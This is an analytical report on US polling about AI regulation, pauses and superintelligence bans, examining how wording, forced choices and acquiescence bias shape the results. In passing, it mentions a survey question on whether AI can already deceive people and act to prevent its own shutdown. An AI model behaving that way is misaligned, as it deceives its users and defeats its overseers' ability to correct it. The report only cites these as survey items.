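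The vast majority of midterm measures to restrict data centres passed, and Sanders took the results as grounds for a national ban. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI and the Likely Future of AI Policy* replies that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from local bans to rules on approval and zoning. Cato, a libertarian think tank, is right that these votes don't amount to a national mandate. But some of the measures were bans or moratoriums, so voters will sometimes choose to halt data centres, at least near where they live.

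The sceptics can accept that a majority wants binding standards. They deny that majorities want a halt, or that advocates could win one by asking. The hardest figure for them to explain is the Future of Life Institute's 64% support for an immediate pause. The best test would ask respondents to choose between strict rules and a halt. If most people still chose the halt, the sceptics would have to rely on Leicht's argument that a popular demand can still make bad law.

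### The benefits, and China

Voters may also want things from AI that they would lose by slowing it. Eric Levitz's late-2025 Vox article, *What the public really thinks about AI*, disagrees with Democrats who treat AI as hated by the public. They had emphasised a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. Levitz points out that only 35% expected a negative one. He describes the other two thirds as expecting positive or neutral effects, which is generous, since 48% gave neither answer and some of them may not have known. He still says voters are worried about AI and support more regulation.

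Daniel Castro bases a strategy for Congress on this ambivalence. *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, his November 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, describes two possible coalitions. One would join progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, as in the emerging alliance of Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Castro expects this coalition to pursue moratoriums on data centres, pauses in AI development, wide-ranging regulation and heavy taxes on AI companies. The other would unite Democrats and Republicans who want to strengthen American leadership in AI and spread its benefits. He names the Democratic governors Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, who have resisted blanket opposition to data centres.

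Castro also criticises a memo by Third Way, a centrist Democratic group, that places itself between "Reckless Optimists", who oppose meaningful oversight, and "Reactionary Pessimists", who want a ban or an indefinite pause. He thinks its middle course of guardrails, consumer protection and help for workers leaves out what government should do to speed AI up. His own safeguards include environmental standards, more money for safety research and making data centres pay their share of electricity costs. None of these would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which most voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll wanted. Castro's proposals may be good policy, but on this point they are further from polled opinion than the FRONTIER Act is.

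His argument is mainly about what advocates can expect to get. If he is right, people who support AI rules could end up backing a coalition that wants faster development. The usual reason for preferring that coalition is competition with China. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, in which voters preferred caution, counts against that reason, although the Institute chose the question. A stronger test would be a question written jointly with an industry group that mentions both China and the benefits lost through caution.

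American polls also cover only part of the public that a worldwide pause would affect. One critic of Elmore's proposal cited Ipsos figures showing that Americans are among the most pessimistic in the world about AI products. Elmore replied that the United States will lead AI policy, and that the Ipsos question was about today's products rather than future danger. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that people in more optimistic countries would accept a pause.

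### The disputed questions

The two sides part on five questions that evidence can help to settle:

1. What do people want when pollsters offer them the whole range from rules to a ban? Advocates of a pause see a majority for stopping, while Leicht and Social Europe see one for regulation.
2. How much of the support depends on the wording? ITIF thinks leading questions can produce it, and repeated surveys on a pause suggest that much of it survives.
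3. Do policymakers misjudge public opinion? Advocates usually assume so, but the Senate's vote on the moratorium suggests that they sometimes read it well.
4. How much does AI weigh in people's votes? Hall thinks very little for now, and McGuire expects that to change by 2028.
5. Does public support turn into law? Elmore expects pressure to produce stronger laws, and Leicht expects it to produce worse ones.

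## What people say they want, from rules to a ban

Pollsters have asked Americans about nearly every step between voluntary commitments and a ban, but rarely about all of them in one survey, so comparing support for them means comparing polls with different samples and wording. News organisations, universities and the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, none of which campaigns on AI, ran most of the polls on regulation and the pace of AI development. Many of the polls on a pause or superintelligence come from advocacy groups.

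### Pace

The latest large poll on the pace of AI development comes from the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the news agency and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that about eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

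Other pollsters had similar findings earlier in the year. From 23 to 26 January, Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,005 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. Of these, 60% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, about 30% thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 17 to 23 February in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

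The Economist and the polling company YouGov asked Americans about the pace of AI twice. In the first poll, from 9 to 11 May, 71% said AI was advancing too fast. In the second, from 29 May to 1 June, 65% of 1,604 adult citizens said so, while 22% were content with the pace and 1% wanted it faster (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). The six-point drop is slightly more than chance would usually produce between two samples of that size. But the two questions were similar, not identical, so the drop may come from the wording rather than a change in opinion.

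In these polls, 60% to 71% of people said AI is moving too fast, and at most 8% wanted it to move faster. The share who think the pace is right varies more, from about a fifth to nearly a third, partly because only some pollsters let people say they aren't sure.

People can answer "too fast" without wanting any particular law. Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, so a voter who is tired of customer service chatbots could give the same answer as one who fears losing control of superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, and that he didn't think he could do anything to control the technology.

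A fair number of Republicans seem to dislike the pace of AI without wanting the government to do more about it. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In a university survey from February and March, only 53% said the government had done too little to regulate it. The surveys differ in date and method, so the 13-point gap is rough.

### Regulation

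The best single source on regulation is the University of Pennsylvania survey, for which the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. Respondents were asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 65% said "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the full question.

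The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), emphasizes that majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Republican majority is thin. With 519 Republicans in the sample and an allowance for weighting, the margin of error is between five and six points, so the true figure could be slightly under half. Among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% also said the government had done too little. Only 84 respondents were that optimistic, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that wanting more regulation doesn't depend on disliking AI.

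Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,397 adults by dialling random telephone numbers from 19 to 23 March. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate the use of AI and 13% thought it was doing enough. Unlike Annenberg's respondents, Quinnipiac's couldn't answer "about the right amount", which may explain some of the difference. Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% thought it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% thought it was very urgent.

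All three surveys came before the White House's executive order in June and its agreement with AI companies in September, so respondents were judging a government that had done very little. Some of them might be satisfied with voluntary schemes. People who answered "too little" could want anything from labels on AI-generated political advertisements to a licensing system. When Quinnipiac asked about such advertisements, 45% preferred disclosure, 38% a complete ban and 11% no federal rules, so most people wanted a rule on that narrow subject, at least.

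Americans are less sure who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% weren't sure. Supporters of preemption could cite the 52%, but people who want Washington to lead don't necessarily want it to stop the states from acting. When Fox News polled 1,001 voters in mid-December 2025 and included the technology industry as an option, they split almost evenly between the industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%) (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, 54% thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, and 51% thought the federal government should. Advocates of binding standards rarely mention these answers. Some voters may have meant only that companies should answer for what they build, but others seem willing to let the industry police itself.

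Most people also doubt that the government can regulate AI properly. In the January Fox News poll, 63% lacked confidence in its ability to do so, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. In Pew's 2026 study, the share was 67%, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. If 74% of adults think the government is doing too little and 67% doubt that it can regulate AI, at least 41% hold both views. A campaign that promises a strong new agency could lose some of these people once they learn that the government would run it.

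Polls on specific safety rules come mainly from advocacy groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported a plan, described as one President Trump was considering, to let the federal government test advanced AI systems for national security risks before their public release. That included 47% who supported it strongly, while about 12% were opposed. Trump's name must have helped with this audience. The question also left open whether companies would have to accept the tests, and the order Trump signed three weeks later made participation voluntary. The poll therefore shows that Republicans will accept testing before release when their own president proposes it, but it doesn't show that they support a binding standard.

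The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey asked about binding rules more directly. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. About as many wanted AI companies to face rules like those for drug makers, with extensive testing before a product reaches the public. Twelve percent opposed strong regulation. This matches the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, whose respondents chose mandatory standards over every alternative.

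### Slowing and stopping

The CBS News and YouGov poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) makes the clearest distinction between slowing AI development and stopping it. Among the 2,051 adults interviewed from 16 to 18 September 2026, the most common view was that development should slow down, and very few people wanted to stop it completely. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

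Most respondents also thought that the United States had to develop AI to stay competitive and do so faster than China. The country could go slower and still stay ahead if its lead is large enough or if China slows down too, but many respondents may never have considered the two answers together. Other polls suggest that people care less about competition with China than about caution. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, while eight in ten said the same of human control of AI. When Fox News made voters choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China.

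An agreement between the two countries would satisfy both wishes, but Americans are split on working with other governments. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Only Americans took part in these polls, so the results can't show whether people in Britain or China would accept the worldwide pause that Holly Elmore proposes.

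Pausing AI is a narrower idea than stopping it, and it polls much better. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had just announced. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligence, and 25% were opposed. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour. The firm asked about both measures together, so the results can't separate support for the pause from support for the ban.

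Support for a pause ranged from 49% to 61% in the 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, Rethink Priorities and YouGov, and has since reached 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey and 68% in Data for Progress's. Opposition has moved much less, from between 19% and 25% in the 2023 polls to 25% in Data for Progress's. Support changes mainly as people move into or out of the group that takes neither side. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know, while only about 7% took neither side in Data for Progress's. A cautious reading is that about half the public actively favours some kind of pause, a quarter opposes it and the remaining quarter will lean towards it if pollsters ask them to choose.

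A majority can thus support a pause while almost nobody wants to stop AI. People seem to distinguish between the AI they already use, which CBS News' respondents expected to help with medical discoveries and everyday tasks, and more powerful systems that companies haven't yet built. But they still prefer strict rules to a pause, which had 64% support in the Future of Life Institute's survey, nine points less than heavy regulation. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, lists the three most popular approaches in each group of respondents in its full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The immediate pause is among the top three for women, people without a college degree, people in households earning under $50,000 and people who have never used AI tools, but not for Democrats, Republicans or independents.

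Blocking local AI data centres is one kind of halt that has majority support without a safety argument. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 24% supported one. YouGov's May to June poll found 60% opposed and 24% in support. Annenberg let people say "neither", and found 49% opposed and 21% in support. Among opponents in the Quinnipiac poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so it could not have detected opposition based on fear of advanced AI.

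### Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's survey is also the most detailed on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching some by text message and others through an online panel. According to the report, all were randomly selected, but a random sample from an online panel excludes anyone who never joined it.

Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, such as making scientific discoveries, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. They read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, followed by a reasonably balanced summary in which critics warned of extreme risks and proponents expected enormous benefits. They also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level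 to superhuman AI could be rapid, "potentially within months or even weeks". This forecast is disputed and may have made the danger seem closer.

Besides the 30% who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, 34% said nobody should until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the Institute is a donor to its publisher. Another 16% took what Bryson Gillette calls an ambiguous position. The last 16% wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as fast as possible, which only 5% chose. In total, 64% wanted a ban or a safety condition. The same share wanted an immediate pause, but that result came from a different question.

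Older results from the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey look much more radical. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63% supported banning the development of artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. These figures are dated, since chatbots were less than a year or so old at the time, and the Institute didn't define its terms for advanced AI. The survey also didn't offer a conditional ban. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute offered both a permanent ban and a conditional one, and the two together drew 64%, close to the 63% in the AIMS survey. About half of the people who backed a ban in 2023 would probably have accepted proof of safety instead if the survey had offered that option.

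The AIMS figures also depend on how the questions were worded. In the same survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was about opposition. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people would apparently have agreed with either statement. For the same reason, true support for a ban is probably lower than 63%.

People can want restrictions on AI without expecting catastrophe. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, only 22% agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 66% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. It is easier to agree with this, because a risk can be worth avoiding even if it probably won't happen. But in the same survey, two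 thirds thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and nearly as many said so of ending scarcity.

Advocates often say that people who know more about AI are more cautious, but in Bryson Gillette's survey this depended on how knowledge was measured. Among the highest scorers on a test of what AI can already do, 72% wanted a ban or proof of safety, against 49% of the lowest scorers. The test partly measured awareness of danger, because it included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had followed the news about those hazards scored higher. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less cautious, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development. Knowing about AI's failures may make people cautious, while working with AI or using it every day may make them more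 relaxed, but this survey can't separate the two effects.

### The trend since 2023

Long-running measures show American opinion of AI improving until some time in 2025 and then getting worse, rather than turning steadily against it as advocates sometimes say. For example, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) uses a survey series run with Bentley University, in which the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Most people, 52%, now think it does equal amounts of harm and good.

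Two other series follow the same pattern. Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked registered voters three times whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by one point in June 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025, but by March 2026 the two answers were tied at 39%.

Since April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jones has used an automated system to ask 11 new American adults every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) covers 8,551 respondents up to the end of May 2026 and scores the seven possible answers from −3 to +3, where zero is neutral. Jones estimates that the trend changed direction on 18 April 2025, give or take a few weeks. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before then and has fallen by about 0.98 points a year since. It averaged 0.99 over the first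 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30.

An average of 0.46 is still above neutral, so Jones's respondents lean towards more AI development at a time when most Americans say it is going too fast. That fits the CBS News finding that people want AI to slow down but not stop. Acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says, may also contribute. His respondents come from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and fewer than 5% of them are 65 or older, so the average is less reliable than the trend. Jones warns against exaggerating the decline, which he thinks contradicts "narratives of extreme change".

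Demand for regulation has grown more slowly than dissatisfaction with AI. In Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share expecting it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share saying the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI had less room to rise, and went only from 69% to 74%, barely more than sampling error could produce.

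Support for regulation also predates ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 71% of Americans wanted national rules for AI. In a Monmouth University poll from early 2023, 55% favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In the same poll, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good and 9% expected the opposite. Those two figures are close to Gallup's for 2026 and, according to AI Impacts, to Monmouth's own from 2015. Advocates can take this stability as a sign that the majority is real. A sceptic could reply that people who wanted AI regulated in 2017, when few of them had knowingly used it, would probably say the same about any unfamiliar technology.

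Views on the pace of AI may have changed more. The share of people who said "too quickly" in Pew's February 2026 survey was 14 points higher than the share who said "too fast" in the 2023 AIMS survey. Both surveys let people say they weren't sure, but their methods and wording differ, so this is only a rough estimate of the change.

Elmore worried that people would become less willing to pause AI once they used it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between April 2025 and March 2026, yet opinion of AI worsened over the same period. Gallup also found that familiarity with AI and doubts about it grew together. Daily users are still friendlier to AI than other people in the Future of Life Institute's survey, so using AI may make individuals less willing to pause it, but the effect hasn't been strong enough to win over the public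 as a whole.

### Party, age and sex

Majorities in both parties favour more regulation, but the gap between them depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and in Annenberg's the gap was 24 points. When Fox News asked in May whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, the gap was only six points, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing the public interest. The parties agree fairly well that people need protection from AI, but disagree more on whether the current Republican-led government is failing to provide it.

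Jones similarly proposes, as a hypothesis for further study, that people are more willing to support a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. In his tracker, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats in every month since December 2024, just after their party won the presidency and Congress. If he is right, Republican demand for AI rules may grow and Democratic demand may fall after the presidency changes parties.

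The gap between the parties on whether AI is advancing too quickly may be widening too. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. In the AP-NORC poll, published in October, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans did. By then Trump had publicly resisted a slowdown, and Republicans may have followed him. Elmore feared a similar shift in reverse if he ever adopted her cause. But the two pollsters use different methods, and CBS News reported in September that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship. If one pollster repeated its question, the results would show whether the gap is widening.

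Neither party has yet gained a clear lead in public trust on AI. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump, 24% answered "about the same" for AI regulation, the highest share for any of the eight.

Results by age are harder to summarise because they contradict each other. In the YouGov poll of 9 to 11 May, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Older voters were also more worried about pace in the January Fox News poll. A year earlier, an Axios Harris poll of 2,123 adults found that 91% of baby boomers, 74% of Gen Z and 63% of millennials wanted companies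 to take AI creation slowly, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). In the Fox News poll of May 2026, older voters were also more likely to consider regulation urgent, by 84% to 69%.

Younger people, though, have turned against AI faster. The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more in favour of a careful approach than those over 65, and in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. One possible explanation is that older people dislike the speed of AI and look to government to control it, while younger people expect AI to hurt them personally and trust nobody to prevent it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Gen Z expected fewer jobs, more than any other generation. Gallup also found that only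 20% of adults under 30 trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier. This explanation would account for most of the results, but not for the Fox News poll.

Men and women differ more consistently. In Quinnipiac's poll, 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Men were also more supportive of AI development in Jones's data, and they made up two thirds of the small group in the Future of Life Institute's survey who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead.

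The main results, from a general judgement on pace to a permanent ban, are as follows.

| Measure | Support | Opposition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (a judgement, not a measure), published October 2026 | 64% | 35% (27% about right, 8% too slow) | Los Angeles Times |
| More regulation: government has done too little, February to March 2026 | 65% | 34% (26% about right, 8% too much) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
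| More regulation: government isn't doing enough, March 2026 | 74% | 13% | Quinnipiac University |
| Government testing before release, Republican voters only, May 2026 | 77% | 12% | ARI |
| Slow, heavily regulated development, autumn 2025 | 73% | 12% | Future of Life Institute |
| Pause on AI research, 2023 | 51% | 25% | Rethink Priorities |
| Pause on advanced AI together with a ban on superintelligence, September 2026 | 68% | 25% | Common Dreams |
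| No superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe, or ever, autumn 2025 | 64% | 16% (another 16% ambiguous) | Bryson Gillette |
| No superhuman AI ever, autumn 2025 | 30% | 66% (34% would accept it once safe, 16% ambiguous, 16% want it to go ahead) | Transformer, Bryson Gillette |

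## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Several of the majorities in that table would have been smaller if the pollster had worded the question differently, and at least one would have disappeared. Much depends on the answers offered and the downsides mentioned for each.

### How a question produces a yes

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, may come from politeness or from a wish to finish the survey and collect the reward. Suppose that 60% of the public favour slowing AI development and 40% oppose it, but one person in five agrees with any statement. If a pollster asks whether people agree that AI development should slow down, 68% say yes: the 20% who always agree, plus 60% of the other 80%. If a second pollster asks the same public whether they agree that AI development should *not* slow down, 52% say yes (20% plus 40% of the other 80%),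 so the two polls find majorities for opposite positions.

If *a* is the share who agree with anything and *p* is the share of everyone else who hold the view, the two results are

*a* + (1 − *a*)*p* and *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

Some respondents show acquiescence bias, meaning they agree with any statement put to them. If everyone else agrees with either a statement or its opposite, but not both, the two percentages add up to 100% plus the share who agree with both. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 71% agreed with a statement supporting regulation that slows AI development and 37% agreed with one opposing it, which suggests an acquiescence rate of about 8%. Removing those people leaves 63 supporters among the other 92 in every 100, or roughly 68%. If some people had no view and agreed with neither statement, acquiescence was more common than 8% and real support was lower.

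Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Pollsters can avoid this with a forced choice, a question that makes respondents pick between two stated positions. But the result then depends on which alternative the pollster offers. A policy can win easily against an alternative that hardly anyone wants, even if it would lose to a sensible one.

Leaving out trade-offs also inflates support. In a 2023 survey by GovAI, a British research organisation, 92% of respondents agreed that AI needs careful management, but agreeing with that commits them to nothing. In *AI Governance*, the American nonprofit Fathom argues that standard polling mostly finds easy agreement of this kind, which is little use to people who write policy. Its survey of 2,036 people in early 2026 therefore described the trade-offs that some principles would involve. According to Axios' *Americans want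 AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when the question said it would require the United States to cede control.

Some people answer questions they have never considered. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. He studied interviews in which researchers asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some subjects, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people changed sides between interviews as if by chance. AI policy is likely to produce non-attitudes because it is technical and new to most people. Rethink Priorities (2023) said more work was needed to make sure its own poll questions drew out meaningful attitudes rather than "pseudo-opinions".

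People who make up an answer on the spot have little to base it on except the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov named some possible causes later in the same survey, 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be worried about humanity ending, so naming the danger probably created some of the concern.

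A question can also give people a reason to approve. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), people were mostly negative about AI in war when asked about it in the abstract. The firm then told them that the US military had used AI to help identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace that would otherwise have been impossible, and more of them favoured this than opposed it.

### One question about a pause, five results

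Researchers measure the effect of wording with split-ballot experiments, in which random halves or thirds of a sample get different wordings of one question. Because the groups are random, a difference too large for sampling error must come from the wording. The best-known such experiment on AI policy concerned a six-month pause.

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause on some AI development because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked the adults whether they would support such a pause. The question gave only one side of the argument, and the survey drew criticism. A few days later, YouGov tested three wordings, each on a random third of a new sample of 1,000 people. Rethink Priorities asked its own version on 21 April.

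| Wording | Support | Opposition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter and its signatories' fears, 3 April | 69% | 13% | YouGov |
| The same words, 7 to 11 April | 61% | 19% | YouGov |
| No arguments at all, 7 to 11 April | 57% | 22% | YouGov |
| The letter, the fears and the critics' reply, 7 to 11 April | 60% | 20% | YouGov |
| "Some" technology leaders for, "other technology leaders" against, 21 April | 51% | 25% | Rethink Priorities |

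YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the versions it tried. The conclusion holds for large effects, since adding the critics' reply lowered support for the pause by only one point. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could easily have missed a real difference of five or six points.

The first two rows have identical wording, yet support fell by eight points within about a week, which is more than any change of wording achieved and too much for chance. The second sample contained only citizens, and the letter was no longer fresh news. The preceding questions also differed. In the first survey, people had just been asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, while in the second they had already considered nine ways humanity might end. Nobody can say which of these differences mattered most, but poll results evidently depend on more than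 the wording of the question.

Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain why its result was lower still. Its poll also offered a neutral answer, but that can't account for much of the difference, since 24% took neither side, compared with 20% in YouGov's balanced version. The two organisations used different panels and different methods of estimating national opinion, so comparing their polls is not a controlled test of wording.

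Even so, answers about the pause varied less with wording than opinions of AI in general. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48%. It suggested that Monmouth's description might have brought hostile machines to mind, and that its own wider choice of answers might also have contributed. Because two reputable pollsters differed by 39 points within a few months, figures for how many Americans like or dislike AI are worth comparing only when the same pollster has repeated the same question.

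### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

YouGov changed the arguments around a pause but never offered people an alternative policy. The AI Policy Institute did offer alternatives in June 2026, when it gave 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels a series of forced choices. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) lists all the questions and results.

| More popular option | Less popular option | Result |
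|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% |
| No new data centres in the community | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% to 21% |
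| Data centres with AI guardrails | No new data centres in the community | 47% to 38% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails | Data centres with no AI rules | 73% to 6% |

Both rows for the temporary ban describe the same policy, which would last until research proved more powerful systems safe. The ban beat no regulation by 46 points and lost to standards by 45. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42 in every 100 chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. They made up two thirds of those who chose it over no regulation.

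When asked to choose between strict standards and a ban, 64% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans chose standards, which is the result the sceptics' argument needed. The Institute accepts this result, and thinks respondents preferred a ban to deregulation mostly because they rejected having no rules.

A few questions earlier, though, 82% of voters in the same survey had agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. This is also a conditional ban, so an advocate can accurately quote 82% and a sceptic 21%. The policies differ, since a system can be more powerful than today's and still be less intelligent than humans, but the earlier question also offered voters no alternative policy.

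In the Institute's two other agree/disagree questions about control, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, and 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Acquiescence can't explain majorities of this size. Even if 20 of every 100 voters agreed with anything, 66 of the other 80 wanted the off switch, or 82%. The more serious weakness is that the off-switch question mentioned no drawbacks. The Institute says it specified no mechanism, so voters didn't have to consider who would control the switch or which services would stop when someone used it. The question about Congress is also flawed, because it states as a fact that the risk is serious and asks people to agree with that and the remedy together.

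Support for banning data centres depended less on the alternative than support for banning more powerful AI did. When the alternative included guardrails, support for the data centre ban fell by a third, from 57% to 38%, while support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by two thirds. Democrats were evenly split, with 44% preferring a data centre with guardrails and 44% preferring none. Many opponents of data centres worry about electricity and water, which AI safety rules would not affect. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims "majority support" for the data centre with guardrails, but support was only 47%. The guardrails also included retraining for workers, so some of the 19-point drop may be unrelated to safety.

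### What a sponsor's choices can hide

The Institute uses the survey to argue that voters support federal oversight however the question is worded. It compares eight questions, five of them forced choices and three that asked voters to support or oppose a single proposal. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. Voters favored oversight by at least five to two on every question.

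The eight questions covered different policies, so the 19-point range mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the proposals. The mildest proposal, in which government experts test models by arrangement with the companies, got the least support. Support in the three support-or-oppose questions also rose in questionnaire order, from 59% to 65% to 71%. Voters may have preferred the firmer proposals, or they may have become more supportive as they read repeated questions about bioweapons and cyberattacks. Asking the questions in random order would help separate the two explanations. The Institute says it used split-sample experiments for some topics, but its published results show no separate groups for any of the policy questions.

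The Institute also says that it paired most options with their strongest objection. For pre-release testing, voters read that critics expected slower innovation and too much government control. But the Institute left out the strongest objections in the three questions comparing standards, a ban and no regulation, none of which mentions China, slower medical research or the cost of complying with the rules. Few people will choose "no regulation" when its description gives no advantage and says only that AI producers would carry no responsibility. All three questions also came after the statements about losing control, which most voters had just agreed with.

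Some of the Institute's wording may have lowered support for a halt. Its standards option promised safeguards that would keep AI from evading human control, although the Institute notes in its report that this remains an unsolved problem. Voters who chose it could expect both safety and progress. If companies couldn't meet such a standard, it would stop them as effectively as a ban. Some of the 66% might have preferred a halt if they had been told that the safeguards could fail, and the word "ban" may have put off people who would accept a "pause".

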